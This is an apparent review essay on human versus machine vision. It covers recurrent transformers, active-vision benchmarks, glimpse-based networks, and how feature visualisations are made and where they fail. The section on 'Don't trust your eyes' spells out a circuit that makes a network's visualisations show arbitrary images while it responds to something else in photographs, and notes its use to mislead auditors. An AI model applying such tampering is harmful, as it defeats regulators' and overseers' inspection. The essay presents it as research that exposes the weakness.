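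Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained transformers that had only one layer from the start. They ran that layer as many times as a standard transformer has layers, so both models did the same amount of computation. In the table, width is the number of values that describe each token.

| Width | Layers or steps | Accuracy with separate layers | Accuracy with one repeated layer | Weights, separate and repeated |
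|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 22.0 and 2.5 million |
| 768 | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 86.6 and 8.6 million |
| 1,024 | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 304.3 and 14.6 million |

With wide enough tokens, the loop lost almost no performance. It also did different things at different steps. In the medium-sized model, attention located the object best about halfway through, then became worse at this while the network kept improving at naming the object. Some units responded most strongly to simple textures in early steps and to more structured patterns later. A change in the brain's code over time is therefore not evidence that different connections produced it.

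Together these results suggest that the difference between feedforward and recurrent networks is small for labelling still photographs. However, both kinds of transformer stopped after a set number of steps. They had the efficiency of a loop but could not run for longer when needed, as the long curve requires.

### When the picture moves

Most scenes contain movement even when the eyes are still. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys that kept their gaze fixed during 300 ms videos. They compared the responses with those of feedforward networks that processed each frame, recurrent networks, and networks trained on video.

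Feedforward networks predicted a good part of the responses at about 90 to 180 ms but did much worse at about 480 to 570 ms. Video networks did modestly better in the later period, while recurrent networks did no better than feedforward ones. If the times are measured from the start of the video, the later period comes after the video ends, so the responses then may partly reflect memory of the video or a reaction to its disappearance.

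In a harder test, the researchers replaced every object and background with random pixels that moved the same way. A single frame shows only noise, but the motion becomes visible when the frames play in order. The researchers trained a classifier to read the direction of movement from responses to ordinary videos, then tested it on responses to the noise videos. The classifier still worked with signals from the monkeys' IT cortex, but its accuracy fell to chance with signals from the video networks, even though those networks had done better than the others on ordinary videos.

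Loops and training on video were therefore not enough to make the networks represent motion independently of what is moving. Neither the monkeys' classifier nor the networks' had trained on noise, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the monkeys had spent their lives seeing many different surfaces move, and their brains have areas specialised for motion. Even without loops, a network that measures how far each small patch shifts between frames should be able to recover the direction from noise. The failure is therefore better evidence of what these networks had learned to use than of a limit of feedforward processing.

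## Serial attention and eye movements

Processing an unchanging picture repeatedly is different from moving from one part of it to another. To count the oranges on a market stall, a person attends to one orange after another and keeps track of which ones they have counted. Ullman's theory of visual routines and Treisman and Gelade's theory of attention both imply that many judgements need such steps. A vision-language model can work in steps by reasoning in text about a picture. Other networks process a picture as a series of small views and select each view themselves.

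### Tasks that take people longer

Vision-language models may fail at simple tasks such as counting because they cannot examine a picture one part after another. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by comparing the models' accuracy with people's reaction times. Reaction time was a stand-in for the number of steps a person takes, which cannot be observed directly. If a task needs more steps, people should take longer, and a model that cannot perform those steps should make more mistakes.

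The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL on three tasks. In the geometry task, five of six drawings followed the same rule, such as containing parallel lines, and the viewer had to find the one that didn't. The 37 rules were each built from one to four basic elements. The counting task showed one to eight irregular shapes, either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all the same colour or all different colours. In the rotation task, the viewer saw two letters at different angles and decided whether they were the same letter or mirror images.

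Models tended to be less accurate where people were slower. Across the 37 geometric rules, the correlation between people's reaction time and the models' accuracy was −0.73. It was −0.97 in the counting task and −0.88 across rotation angles of up to 90 degrees.

However, people also slow down when a task is hard for reasons other than the number of steps. In the geometry task, the models' accuracy correlated with people's accuracy (0.75) about as strongly as with their reaction time, so the result might reflect difficulty in general. Budny and colleagues write that people keep their accuracy on hard trials by taking more time, but in their own counting data, people's accuracy fell from 98.7% for separate shapes of one colour to 69.9% for overlapping ones.

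When shapes overlapped, giving them different colours raised the models' accuracy from 43.9% to 61.7%, but people's accuracy only from 69.9% to 71.8%. Budny and colleagues think that colours help models to count in words, by listing the red shape, then the blue one, and so on. Shapes of the same colour can't be named this way. This can explain only part of the benefit, because the benefit was nearly as large when models gave a number straight away (17.8 percentage points) as when they counted in text (19.8 points). Colour may also make the outlines easier to separate. In newer models trained to reason at length, the benefit was 28.2 points, which fits the counting explanation better.

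All of these models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments are more useful for separating two easily confused kinds of serial processing.

### Reasoning in text and returning to the image

Without tools, a vision-language model generates each piece of text from the same visual tokens *V*:

text*ₜ* = *f*(*V*, question, earlier text)

The text develops step by step, but *V* never changes. With a cropping tool, the model can choose a region, encode it separately and add the new tokens to its input:

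*Vₜ* = encode(region chosen from the earlier text)

text*ₜ* = *f*(*V*, *V*₁, …, *Vₜ*, question, earlier text)

The new tokens can contain detail that was missing from the first set. Suppose the market photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the price sign takes up 100 of them. If the model shrinks every image to a width of 1,000 pixels, the sign becomes 25 pixels wide, perhaps too small to read. If the model instead crops a region 400 pixels wide around the sign from the original and enlarges it to 1,000, the sign becomes 250 pixels wide. To do this, the model must first detect something worth enlarging, much as a person uses peripheral vision to decide where to look.

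Models sometimes fail for reasons other than missing detail. Budny and colleagues cite Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, who found that image encoders contain enough information for some simple tasks that the full models fail. In such cases, the language model does not use this information well. Cropping the image may still help by removing distracting objects.

Budny and colleagues tested these possibilities on 400 of their hardest trials. They compared models that answered directly, three models trained to reason in text, and one of those three, OpenAI's o3, when it could also crop and rotate images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

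| Task | People | Direct answers | Reasoning in text | o3 with image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 58.0% | 45.5% | 49.3% | 66.0% |
| Counting eight separate shapes, one colour | 96.9% | 58.5% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Counting eight separate shapes, different colours | 93.8% | 75.0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Counting eight overlapping shapes, one colour | 73.5% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Counting eight overlapping shapes, different colours | 73.9% | 14.5% | 29.3% | 28.0% |
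| Rotation | 75.2% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 88.8% |

Reasoning in text hardly helped with rotation, where guessing would score 50%, because it is hard to describe a turning shape in words. Image tools raised o3's score well above the human score, but made no real difference with overlapping shapes, because the shapes still overlap in a cropped image.

Budny and colleagues call this causal evidence that models lack visual serial processing, but that conclusion is too strong for the rotation task. People seem to rotate a shape gradually in their minds, taking longer for larger angles, while software can rotate it in a single operation. The tool may therefore have removed the need for serial processing instead of supplying it. Also, the column for reasoning in text averages three models, so some of o3's advantage may not come from the tools.

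Budny and colleagues describe methods for training a model to tie each step of its written reasoning to a point or box in the image. One model, Molmo, became better at counting after learning to point at objects one by one. Pointing records which objects the model has already counted, but it does not by itself sharpen the model's view of them.

### Puzzles that need repeated looking

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on the ActiveVision benchmark, which has 17 tasks with five puzzles each. In some tasks, the viewer must scan the whole picture, for example to count separate areas of grassland in an aerial view. In others, the viewer must follow a rope through many crossings and list the labels along it, or find every fabric patch that matches a template.

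A program drew each puzzle, so the researchers knew the correct answer. An image generator then made the drawing look like a photograph. The researchers made the shapes, routes and positions irregular to prevent a model from describing the picture once in words and answering from the description. Twenty scattered dots, for instance, form 190 pairs, each with its own distance and direction.

The table shows each model's accuracy at its highest reasoning setting, and the accuracy of three of the models when they could write code and process the images themselves.

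| Observer | Without tools | With code and image tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Three people, on average | 96.1% | – |

People took about 34 seconds per puzzle, long enough for roughly 100 fixations. Longer reasoning helped the models much less. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved two puzzles, no more than it solved when given only the question and not the picture. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved nine, at almost a hundred times the cost per puzzle.

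These figures are imprecise because the test had only 85 puzzles. A score of nine is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 6% to 19%, so the models could easily rank differently in another test. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks, but each task had only five puzzles, and a model able to solve one puzzle in five would still fail all five about a third of the time. Only three people took the test, but they all scored between 94.1% and 97.6%, and chance cannot explain such a large gap between people and models.

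Scoring also required an exact match, so a model that counted nine regions instead of ten got no credit. If a rope passes ten labels and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it will list all ten correctly only about 35% of the time. People were scored the same way, but the rule could still make a model with useful partial ability appear almost unable to do the task.

Zhang and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that strict scoring hid little partial success. In three tasks that asked for an ordered list, models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and they never produced a perfect list in 18 complete runs of the benchmark. When asked to name the differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest settings missed every real difference and reported no false ones, so it seems to have answered "none" by default.

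These errors only partly support the view that machine vision falls behind after the first glance. If the number of steps is the problem, performance should decline as a task gets longer. Counting showed this pattern, because models missed a larger share of objects in more crowded pictures. Tracing did not, because the models failed at the start. A model that could take single steps but tended to lose its place would usually fail later along the route. The early failures suggest that the models could not locate the rope or its labels precisely enough to begin.

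Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole gap to a lack of active observation. But they did not test people with their eyes held still, so their results cannot show how much of people's success came from eye movements and how much came from shifting attention or seeing fine detail better. The scores are also for models from July 2026, and later models could score higher.

### Letting models write code

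The tools helped most where the task had a simple computational solution. For example, a program can compare two silhouettes by cutting them out and measuring their outlines. The three coding agents solved between 43% and 66% of puzzles of this sort. On route-following tasks, GPT-5.5 solved only 1 of 25 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Claude Fable 5 solved 10. None of the agents could count the closed loops in a tangle of ropes.

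One failed attempt shows how an error in seeing can spoil a correct method. The puzzle showed a connected network of lines and asked how many areas they enclosed. For such a network,

enclosed areas = lines − junctions + 1

The picture had 77 lines and 68 junctions, so the correct answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's program confused some of these lines and junctions with the texture of the cobblestones behind them. It found 67 lines and 56 junctions and answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. In a hedge maze, another agent's program mistook a shaded piece of hedge for a path and ran a route through it. The agent inspected an image of that route and accepted it.

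Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools cannot replace good perception, because an agent that sees poorly cannot tell when its program has failed. The two examples support this, although the wide differences between agents with similar tools show that the model matters too. With tools, an agent took 12 to 15 minutes on an average puzzle, about 25 times as long as a person.

These agents chose which parts of the picture to enlarge, so their vision was active. Being able to look again is therefore not enough for human-like performance. An observer also has to know where to look and recognise what it finds there. General-purpose agents were not specifically designed to do this.

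### The glimpse loop

Some networks are built around looking in steps. They never process the whole picture in full detail. At step *t*, such a network takes a glimpse *gₜ* at location *lₜ*, updates its memory *hₜ*, and uses the memory to choose the next location:

*gₜ* = look(image, *lₜ*)

*hₜ* = update(*hₜ*₋₁, *gₜ*)

*lₜ*₊₁ = choose(*hₜ*)

In the market photograph, a first glimpse at the centre might show the seller and a blurred dark shape to the lower left. The network stores both in its memory and selects the lower left for its next glimpse, because a closer view should help it identify the shape. After a few rounds, it answers from its memory.

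Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the first systematic deep-learning version of serial attention in 2014, in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. Their network took several crops of different sizes around each location, so it had a sharp view of the centre and coarser views of the surroundings. Its memory was a single list of numbers with no spatial layout. For several years, researchers used these models mostly for simple tasks such as recognising digits.

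Training a network to choose where to look is difficult because the gradient gives the effect of a slight change to a weight, but not what the input would have been at an entirely different location. Mnih and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network assigns a probability to each possible location and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training then makes that choice more likely if it led to a good result.

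A recent model described by Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, rewards each choice by how much it reduces the error:

reward = error before the new glimpse − error after it

Suppose the network gives the correct answer, "dog", a probability of 50% before it looks at the lower left and 80% afterwards. The usual measure of error, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the reward is 0.47. The researchers then compare this with the average reward for other pictures at the same step. Looks that helped more than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

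A network can process a picture in pieces without choosing where to look. In *MambaEye*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2025) describe a network that reads hundreds or thousands of tiny patches in sequence and can give an answer after any of them. They liken this to human eye movements, but the patches come from random positions.

### Three recent designs

The models FoAViS, CanViT and AdaptiveNN all use the glimpse loop but differ in the input the network receives at each step and in how it learns to choose the next glimpse.

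| | AdaptiveNN (2025) | CanViT (2026) | FoAViS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | one coarse look at the whole picture, then small square crops | square crops of varying size, each resized to 128 by 128 pixels | points packed densely at the centre and sparsely towards the edge |
| Memory | coarse map | detailed map of the whole scene | map of 64 by 64 positions |
| Choice of location | learned, along with when to stop | random in the main training; preset, uncertainty-based or learned afterwards | learned |
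| Training | recognition and gaze together | first learns to see from random crops; gaze comes later | task and gaze together |

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, designed AdaptiveNN mainly to save computation. The model chooses where to look, estimates how much it would gain from looking further, and stops when that estimate is at or below a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes it stop earlier and saves more computation, without retraining.

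A standard vision transformer reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 billion arithmetic operations per picture. AdaptiveNN, built from the same kind of transformer, did about as well with 2.86 billion. The reduction in computation was larger when the network had to identify small speed-limit signs in photographs taken from moving cars, presumably because most of a street scene has nothing to do with the sign. On that task, AdaptiveNN matched an ordinary network's accuracy of about 90% with roughly one twenty-eighth of the computation.

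Berreby and colleagues trained CanViT to interpret scenes without also training it to choose where to look. They gave it a billion glimpses of 13.2 million pictures, at random positions and zoom levels. After each glimpse, it had to predict how DINOv3, a vision transformer that processes the whole picture at once, would represent the entire scene, including areas CanViT had not yet seen.

They then tested how well CanViT could label every region of a scene. The score is the area where the network's label and the correct label overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, averaged over the categories. CanViT scored 38.5% after one coarse view of the whole scene and 45.9% after further glimpses. The best earlier network of this kind had scored 27.6%. CanViT beat that score even when it took its glimpses in an unhelpful order, so the earlier networks' main weakness was probably in how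 they processed and stored what they viewed rather than in how they chose where to look.

CanViT reached a higher peak accuracy when it went from coarse views to fine ones than when it went from fine to coarse, although both orders eventually included the same crops. When it received the same full view repeatedly, its accuracy rose and then fell, so extra processing helped briefly, but lasting improvement required new views. The learned rules for choosing crops did better than the preset and uncertainty-based ones over the first four choices after the initial view.

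FoAViS has the most eye-like sampling of the three. For a point at horizontal distance *x* and vertical distance *y* from the current fixation, it calculates

*ρ* = log √(*x*² + *y*²)

and the point's angle around the fixation. It then samples the image at 64 values of *ρ* and 64 angles, evenly spaced in both. Even spacing in *ρ* means that each ring of samples is a fixed percentage larger than the one inside it. If the rings ran from a radius of 1 pixel to 224 pixels, each would be about 9% larger than the last. The gap between rings would be 0.9 pixels at a distance of 10 pixels and 9 pixels at a distance of 100. The primate visual cortex devotes space to the centre and edge of the visual field in roughly the same way.

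This arrangement has a drawback for a convolutional network. If the dog moves sideways, its pattern in the grid of samples changes shape, so a filter that has learned the old pattern may not match the new one. But if the dog doubles in size around the fixation point, log 2 is added to every *ρ* and the pattern only shifts along the grid. FoAViS converts its results back to ordinary image positions before storing them, which lets it combine glimpses from different places.

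Hassler and colleagues report that FoAViS performed better when it learned where to look while learning the task than when it trained on random locations. The difference remained when they gave the randomly trained version the learned sequence of fixations during the test. A good gaze strategy therefore improved what the network learned as well as the input it received during the test.

### Saving computation or seeing like a person

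For a still picture, choosing views well mainly speeds up the answer. Berreby and colleagues point out that an observer with perfect sight and memory would reach the same accuracy with any order of views, given enough of them. Choosing views well saves processing only if the network stops early. CanViT's full coarse-to-fine sequence of 21 glimpses, each 128 by 128 pixels, takes in 344,064 pixels, more than the 262,144 in a complete 512 by 512 picture.

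The evidence for human-like gaze is better. Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN only to classify ImageNet pictures, then compared the regions it chose in other photographs with where about 60 people had looked. On their scale, 0 meant choosing at random and 1 meant following a single, typical person. AdaptiveNN consistently scored above 1. This is possible because one person's gaze has its own quirks, so a network that picks generally informative places can predict the group better. The network often chose faces, hands and objects people were using.

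In a further test, 39 judges saw pairs of gaze patterns or difficulty ratings, one from a person and one supposedly from a machine, and tried to pick the machine's. When the machine was AdaptiveNN, they were right 50 to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They identified random patterns at least 80% of the time, so they could recognise clearly unnatural behaviour. The network's estimates of picture difficulty also correlated with ten people's ratings, with coefficients from 0.54 to 0.80 depending on the category.

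Wang and colleagues suggest that people could acquire such habits by learning everyday visual tasks, without an inborn interest in faces or bodies. The network shows that such a focus can emerge without anyone programming it. But people chose the categories and took the training photographs, usually placing the subject prominently, so human attention had already shaped what the network learned from. The people in the comparison also had no task while viewing, so agreement may mostly reflect which parts of a photograph stand out to almost any observer.

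People tend not to look straight back at a place they have just examined, which psychologists call inhibition of return. Older models of gaze needed a special rule to reproduce this tendency. According to Hassler and colleagues, FoAViS developed it without being directly rewarded for it, as did a model of visual search by Pourrahimi and Bashivan. A simple explanation is that FoAViS is rewarded for reducing error, and a second look at the same place usually reduces error very little.

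The structure of the eye may have a similar explanation. Hassler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cheung and colleagues let a network learn how to arrange a limited number of sampling points. When the network could move its gaze but not zoom, it learned to pack the points densely in the centre, as the retina does. When it could also zoom, this pattern did not develop. Since CanViT can zoom and people cannot, some differences in how humans and machines look at a scene may be good solutions to different constraints.

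None of this shows that active networks represent objects as people do. AdaptiveNN was compared with people on where it looked and which pictures were hard for it. CanViT learned by imitating DINOv3, a passive network, so any resemblance between its representations and the brain's might come from DINOv3. FoAViS provides evidence that learning to look improves a network's representations for its task, but this does not necessarily make them more human. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing active and passive versions of the same network, trained on the same pictures, on metamers or error consistency.

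### Whether machine vision has to be passive

Machine vision need not be passive. The glimpse networks use standard components and learn to select where to look, store information from earlier glimpses and determine when to stop. Most vision networks are passive because researchers designed them for labelled photographs, and processing a small photograph all at once is simple and takes little computation.

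A weaker form of the claim still holds. On O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor account, seeing requires practical knowledge of how one's own movements change what one sees. These networks fall short of that, because looking at different parts of a photograph never gives them a second viewpoint on the scene.

AdaptiveNN comes closer to meeting that requirement in a robot-control test, where it received written instructions, examined parts of the camera image, and moved a robot, which changed the next image. It completed as many tasks as a version that processed every image in full, using 4.4 to 5.9 times less computation. Wang and colleagues measured task success and computation but did not test whether the system had learned how its view depends on its movements. A robot could succeed by reacting to each new image without being able to predict what it would see after its next move.

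## How feature visualisations are made, and what makes them readable

Tests of accuracy, errors and gaze compare the behaviour of people and networks. Offert and Bell instead relied on feature visualisation, a way to study the inside of a network using pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit. People have to interpret these pictures by eye, so any gap between human and machine vision affects the method.

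### From noise to a strong response

Researchers call the basic procedure activation maximisation. A computer starts with an image *x* of random noise and measures the activation *a*(*x*) of the chosen unit. It then uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this with the new image. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

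Researchers usually subtract a penalty *R*(*x*), which is large for images that look unnatural. The computer then tries to maximise

*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Each step replaces the image with

*x* + *η* × gradient of (*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*))

where *η* is a small step size. If *λ* is 0, only the unit's response matters.

The choice of what to maximise affects the picture. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better images for a category such as "dog" by maximising the network's score for "dog" than by maximising the probability it calculates from all the scores. One possible reason is that lowering the scores for "wolf" and "cat" also raises the probability of "dog", without making the picture any more like a dog.

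The fine patterns that appear without a penalty are closely related to adversarial images. Tiny changes to many pixels add up, so these patterns can raise the activation with less change to the image than an ear or a tail would require.

The design of convolutional networks also contributes to these patterns. Many networks move some filters two pixels at a time to save computation. A filter three pixels wide then covers every other pixel in a row twice and the rest once. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under the filter four times and others only once, so the gradient tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours. Over many steps, these differences can build up into a checkerboard. Olah and his co-authors think this is an important part of the explanation, but they don't claim to understand the patterns fully.

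### What each constraint adds

A frequency penalty discourages fine patterns directly. One simple version adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

*R*(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*₊₁)²

A row of ten pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has nine jumps, so *R* is 9. A row that changes from black to white in one jump has an *R* of 1, and a row that changes gradually in nine equal steps has an *R* of about 0.11. The penalty suppresses the stripes, but it also favours a blurred boundary over a sharp edge, even though edges are among the things networks detect.

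Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, and researchers often rotate and resize it slightly too. This favours pictures that still activate the unit after these small changes. If stripes are one pixel wide, a shift of one pixel swaps black and white, so a pattern that raised the activation may now lower it, but a larger shape such as a dog's ear hardly changes. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%.

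Researchers can also change how the computer searches. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, from coarse to fine. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strength and position of these waves instead of individual pixels, and scaled them so that coarse waves changed faster. Fine patterns could still develop if the gradient consistently pointed towards them. The pictures improved, but the researchers could not tell whether the method only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

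This recipe failed on newer, deeper networks, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The images it produced for a vision transformer had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do, and further random changes to the image did not solve the problem. Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average across natural photographs and adjusts only the phases:

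*x* = inverse Fourier transform of (*r* × *e*^(*iφ*))

Here *r* stands for the fixed magnitudes and *φ* for the phases, and the inverse Fourier transform adds the waves together to make a picture. Fine patterns can't dominate the picture, because their strength is fixed in advance. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because earlier experiments suggested that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty and only two random alterations, cropping and added noise. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents it as the first method to produce such visualisations for large modern networks without a separate model of what images look like.

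Generative priors use a second network, the generator *G*, which learns to turn a list of numbers *z* into a realistic picture. The computer then searches for the list that maximises *a*(*G*(*z*)). This gives the most photographic results, but it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the generator. Suppose a unit responds only to brown fur. A generator trained on photographs of animals may never produce fur without an animal, so the picture shows a whole dog, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the unit detects dogs.

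A picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several images at once, using an objective with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this. One that activated the unit showed a spoon that resembled dog fur in texture and colour.

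### The legibility dilemma

Offert and Bell argue that the easier a visualisation is to read, the less it represents how the network itself sees. Frequency penalties give the image a natural-looking form, and generators also add recognisable objects, but neither the form nor the objects come from the network under study. They therefore regard readable visualisations as illustrations of the network rather than direct traces.

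Fel and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by removing MACO's random alterations one at a time. They estimated how natural the images were by comparing the images' activations in a network with those of real photographs of the same category; the greater the distance, the less natural the image. The table leaves out an optional mask that fades unimportant areas of the image.

| Method | Distance from photographs | Response of the category's unit |
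|---|---|---|
| MACO | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| MACO without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| MACO without random crops or noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Earlier method, adjusting whole waves | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Earlier method without random alterations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Within each method, removing the alterations produced a stronger response and a less natural image, as Offert and Bell would expect. But MACO's images were closer to photographs than those of the earlier method and also activated the unit more strongly, so a better constraint can improve both naturalness and activation. This measure of naturalness relies on a network's activations and is only a rough guide to how easily people can read the images.

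Researchers also influence the images by choosing which methods to keep. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a project on making AI understandable, distinguishes how the computer adjusts the pixels from how researchers adjust the procedure. Researchers try a new penalty or setting, look at the pictures, and keep the change if the pictures make more sense to them. The images can suggest what a unit does, but they can't confirm that units detect features people understand, because researchers chose the method for the understandable images it produces.

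### A unit that responds to shape and a fine pattern

The dilemma assumes that the image with the strongest response is the most faithful one. A simple unit shows why this can be wrong. Its activation is

*a* = *s* + 5*t*

where *s* measures how clearly a dog's shape appears and *t* measures the strength of a fine pattern. To keep the comparison fair, suppose the total amount of both is fixed, so that *s*² + *t*² = 1. The activation is then highest when *s* is 0.20 and *t* is 0.98, and the image is almost all fine pattern.

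Now suppose that in real photographs *s* can reach 1 but *t* never exceeds 0.05.

| Image | *s* | *t* | Response due to shape | Response due to fine pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest response at a fixed total amount | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| Strongest response in a photograph | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

In the photograph, shape supplies 80% of the response. The noise-like image correctly shows the unit's weights, because 0.20 and 0.98 are in the same proportion as 1 and 5. But it is misleading about what activates the unit in photographs, because that also depends on how much shape and fine pattern the photographs contain.

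A penalty can correct that impression or make it worse. Suppose the computer subtracts *ct*² from the activation and *s* can't exceed 1. The best value of *t* is 5 / (2*c*). If *c* is 50, *t* is 0.05, which matches the photographs. If *c* is 5, *t* is 0.5, and the fine pattern is ten times too strong. If *c* is 500, *t* is 0.005, and the image hides the fine pattern, which supplies a fifth of the unit's response in photographs.

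The right penalty therefore depends on facts about photographs that researchers may not know. If *t* could reach 0.4 in photographs, the fine pattern would supply two-thirds of the response, and a visualisation showing a clear dog would be the misleading one. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks do use non-robust features of ordinary photographs, so researchers can't assume that the fine patterns are irrelevant. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that an informative visualisation may sometimes have to look less natural.

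### Building a network that gives false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose an existing unit responds to feathers with strength *F*, and another responds to doughnuts with strength *D*. The researchers added a small classifier whose output *E* is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. They then connected these to three new units:

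*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

*A* = *B* + *C*

where *k* is a large number, such as 100. If a photograph gives *F* = 8 and *D* = 3, then *B* is 0 and *C* is 8, so *A* responds to the feathers. During visualisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. The computer then follows the gradient of the doughnut unit and produces a picture of a doughnut, although *A* ignores doughnuts in photographs.

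The researchers repeated this circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network, and gave each unit the visualisation of a different category. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the *Mona Lisa* by slightly changing the circuit.

Another of their methods, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does (5.10 against 1.25 in the simple example). The researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range produced by photographs. The added units did not affect a ResNet-50's accuracy, but they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical.

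Most developers have no reason to do this, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector who knew about a particular trick could detect it. The demonstrations matter mainly for audits, in which a company might want to hide something from a regulator. They also prove that a network's response to photographs can be unrelated to its visualisations.

### Whether ordinary networks process both in the same way

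To find out whether something similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with, Geirhos and colleagues compared activations in each layer of a standard Inception-V1. They used visualisations of ten randomly chosen categories, because each unit in the last layer has a known category. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. They calculated

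score = (*V* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*)

where *S* is the average similarity in activations between photographs of the same category, *D* is the similarity between photographs of different categories, and *V* is the similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its category. If *S* is 0.50, *D* is 0.30 and *V* is 0.32, for example, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the visualisation is as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another.

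The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. For most of the network, a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas were. This would happen if the visualisation activated the last unit mainly through fine patterns and the photographs activated it mainly through shape.

Visualisations might score badly only because they are unlike the network's training images, so the researchers tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category still produced much more similar activations than visualisations did. But these controls were all natural images, so we can't tell from them whether other synthetic pictures, such as paintings of cats, would also score close to 0.

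Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only last-layer units in one network, visualised with the 2017 recipe. The test is still useful for comparing newer methods such as MACO, but a visualisation could pass it and mislead people. For example, a unit might respond only to grass while its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass.

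### What a maximum can prove

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative. In their mathematical version of the question, a person learns which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, then has to predict the activation for any other image.

Suppose an image consists of a single number, its brightness *x*, between 0 and 1. One unit's activation stays at 0 until *x* is 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Another's rises steadily to 1 at *x* = 0.5, then stays there. Both activations are lowest at *x* = 0 and highest at *x* = 1, so a person could see the same two images for both units. But at *x* = 0.5 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any prediction the person makes from those images will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint.

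The researchers proved that this problem affects neural networks in general, including trained ones, and even units whose activation can only rise as the inputs rise. A guarantee is possible if the activation is constant or depends linearly on a single input. Someone who knows that the activation changes only slowly from one image to the next can sometimes tell whether it will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

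These worst-case results show that some units with the same visualisation behave differently, but not how often training produces such units, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. The proof doesn't rule out people sometimes using visualisations to predict a unit's response better than chance. It also assumes that the person knows nothing about the unit beyond its visualisation. Seeing photographs that activate the unit to different degrees gives them more information, although a finite set of examples still can't guarantee correct predictions for every image.

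### Networks whose images need less help

Offert and Bell considered changes to the visualisation but set aside changes to the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training makes a network's features much easier to visualise directly. This training chooses the weights that minimise

E[max over *δ* of error(*x* + *δ*, *y*)]

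where *y* is the correct label, *δ* is any permitted small change to the image and E is the average over the training images. The weights therefore have to work even after the most damaging change.

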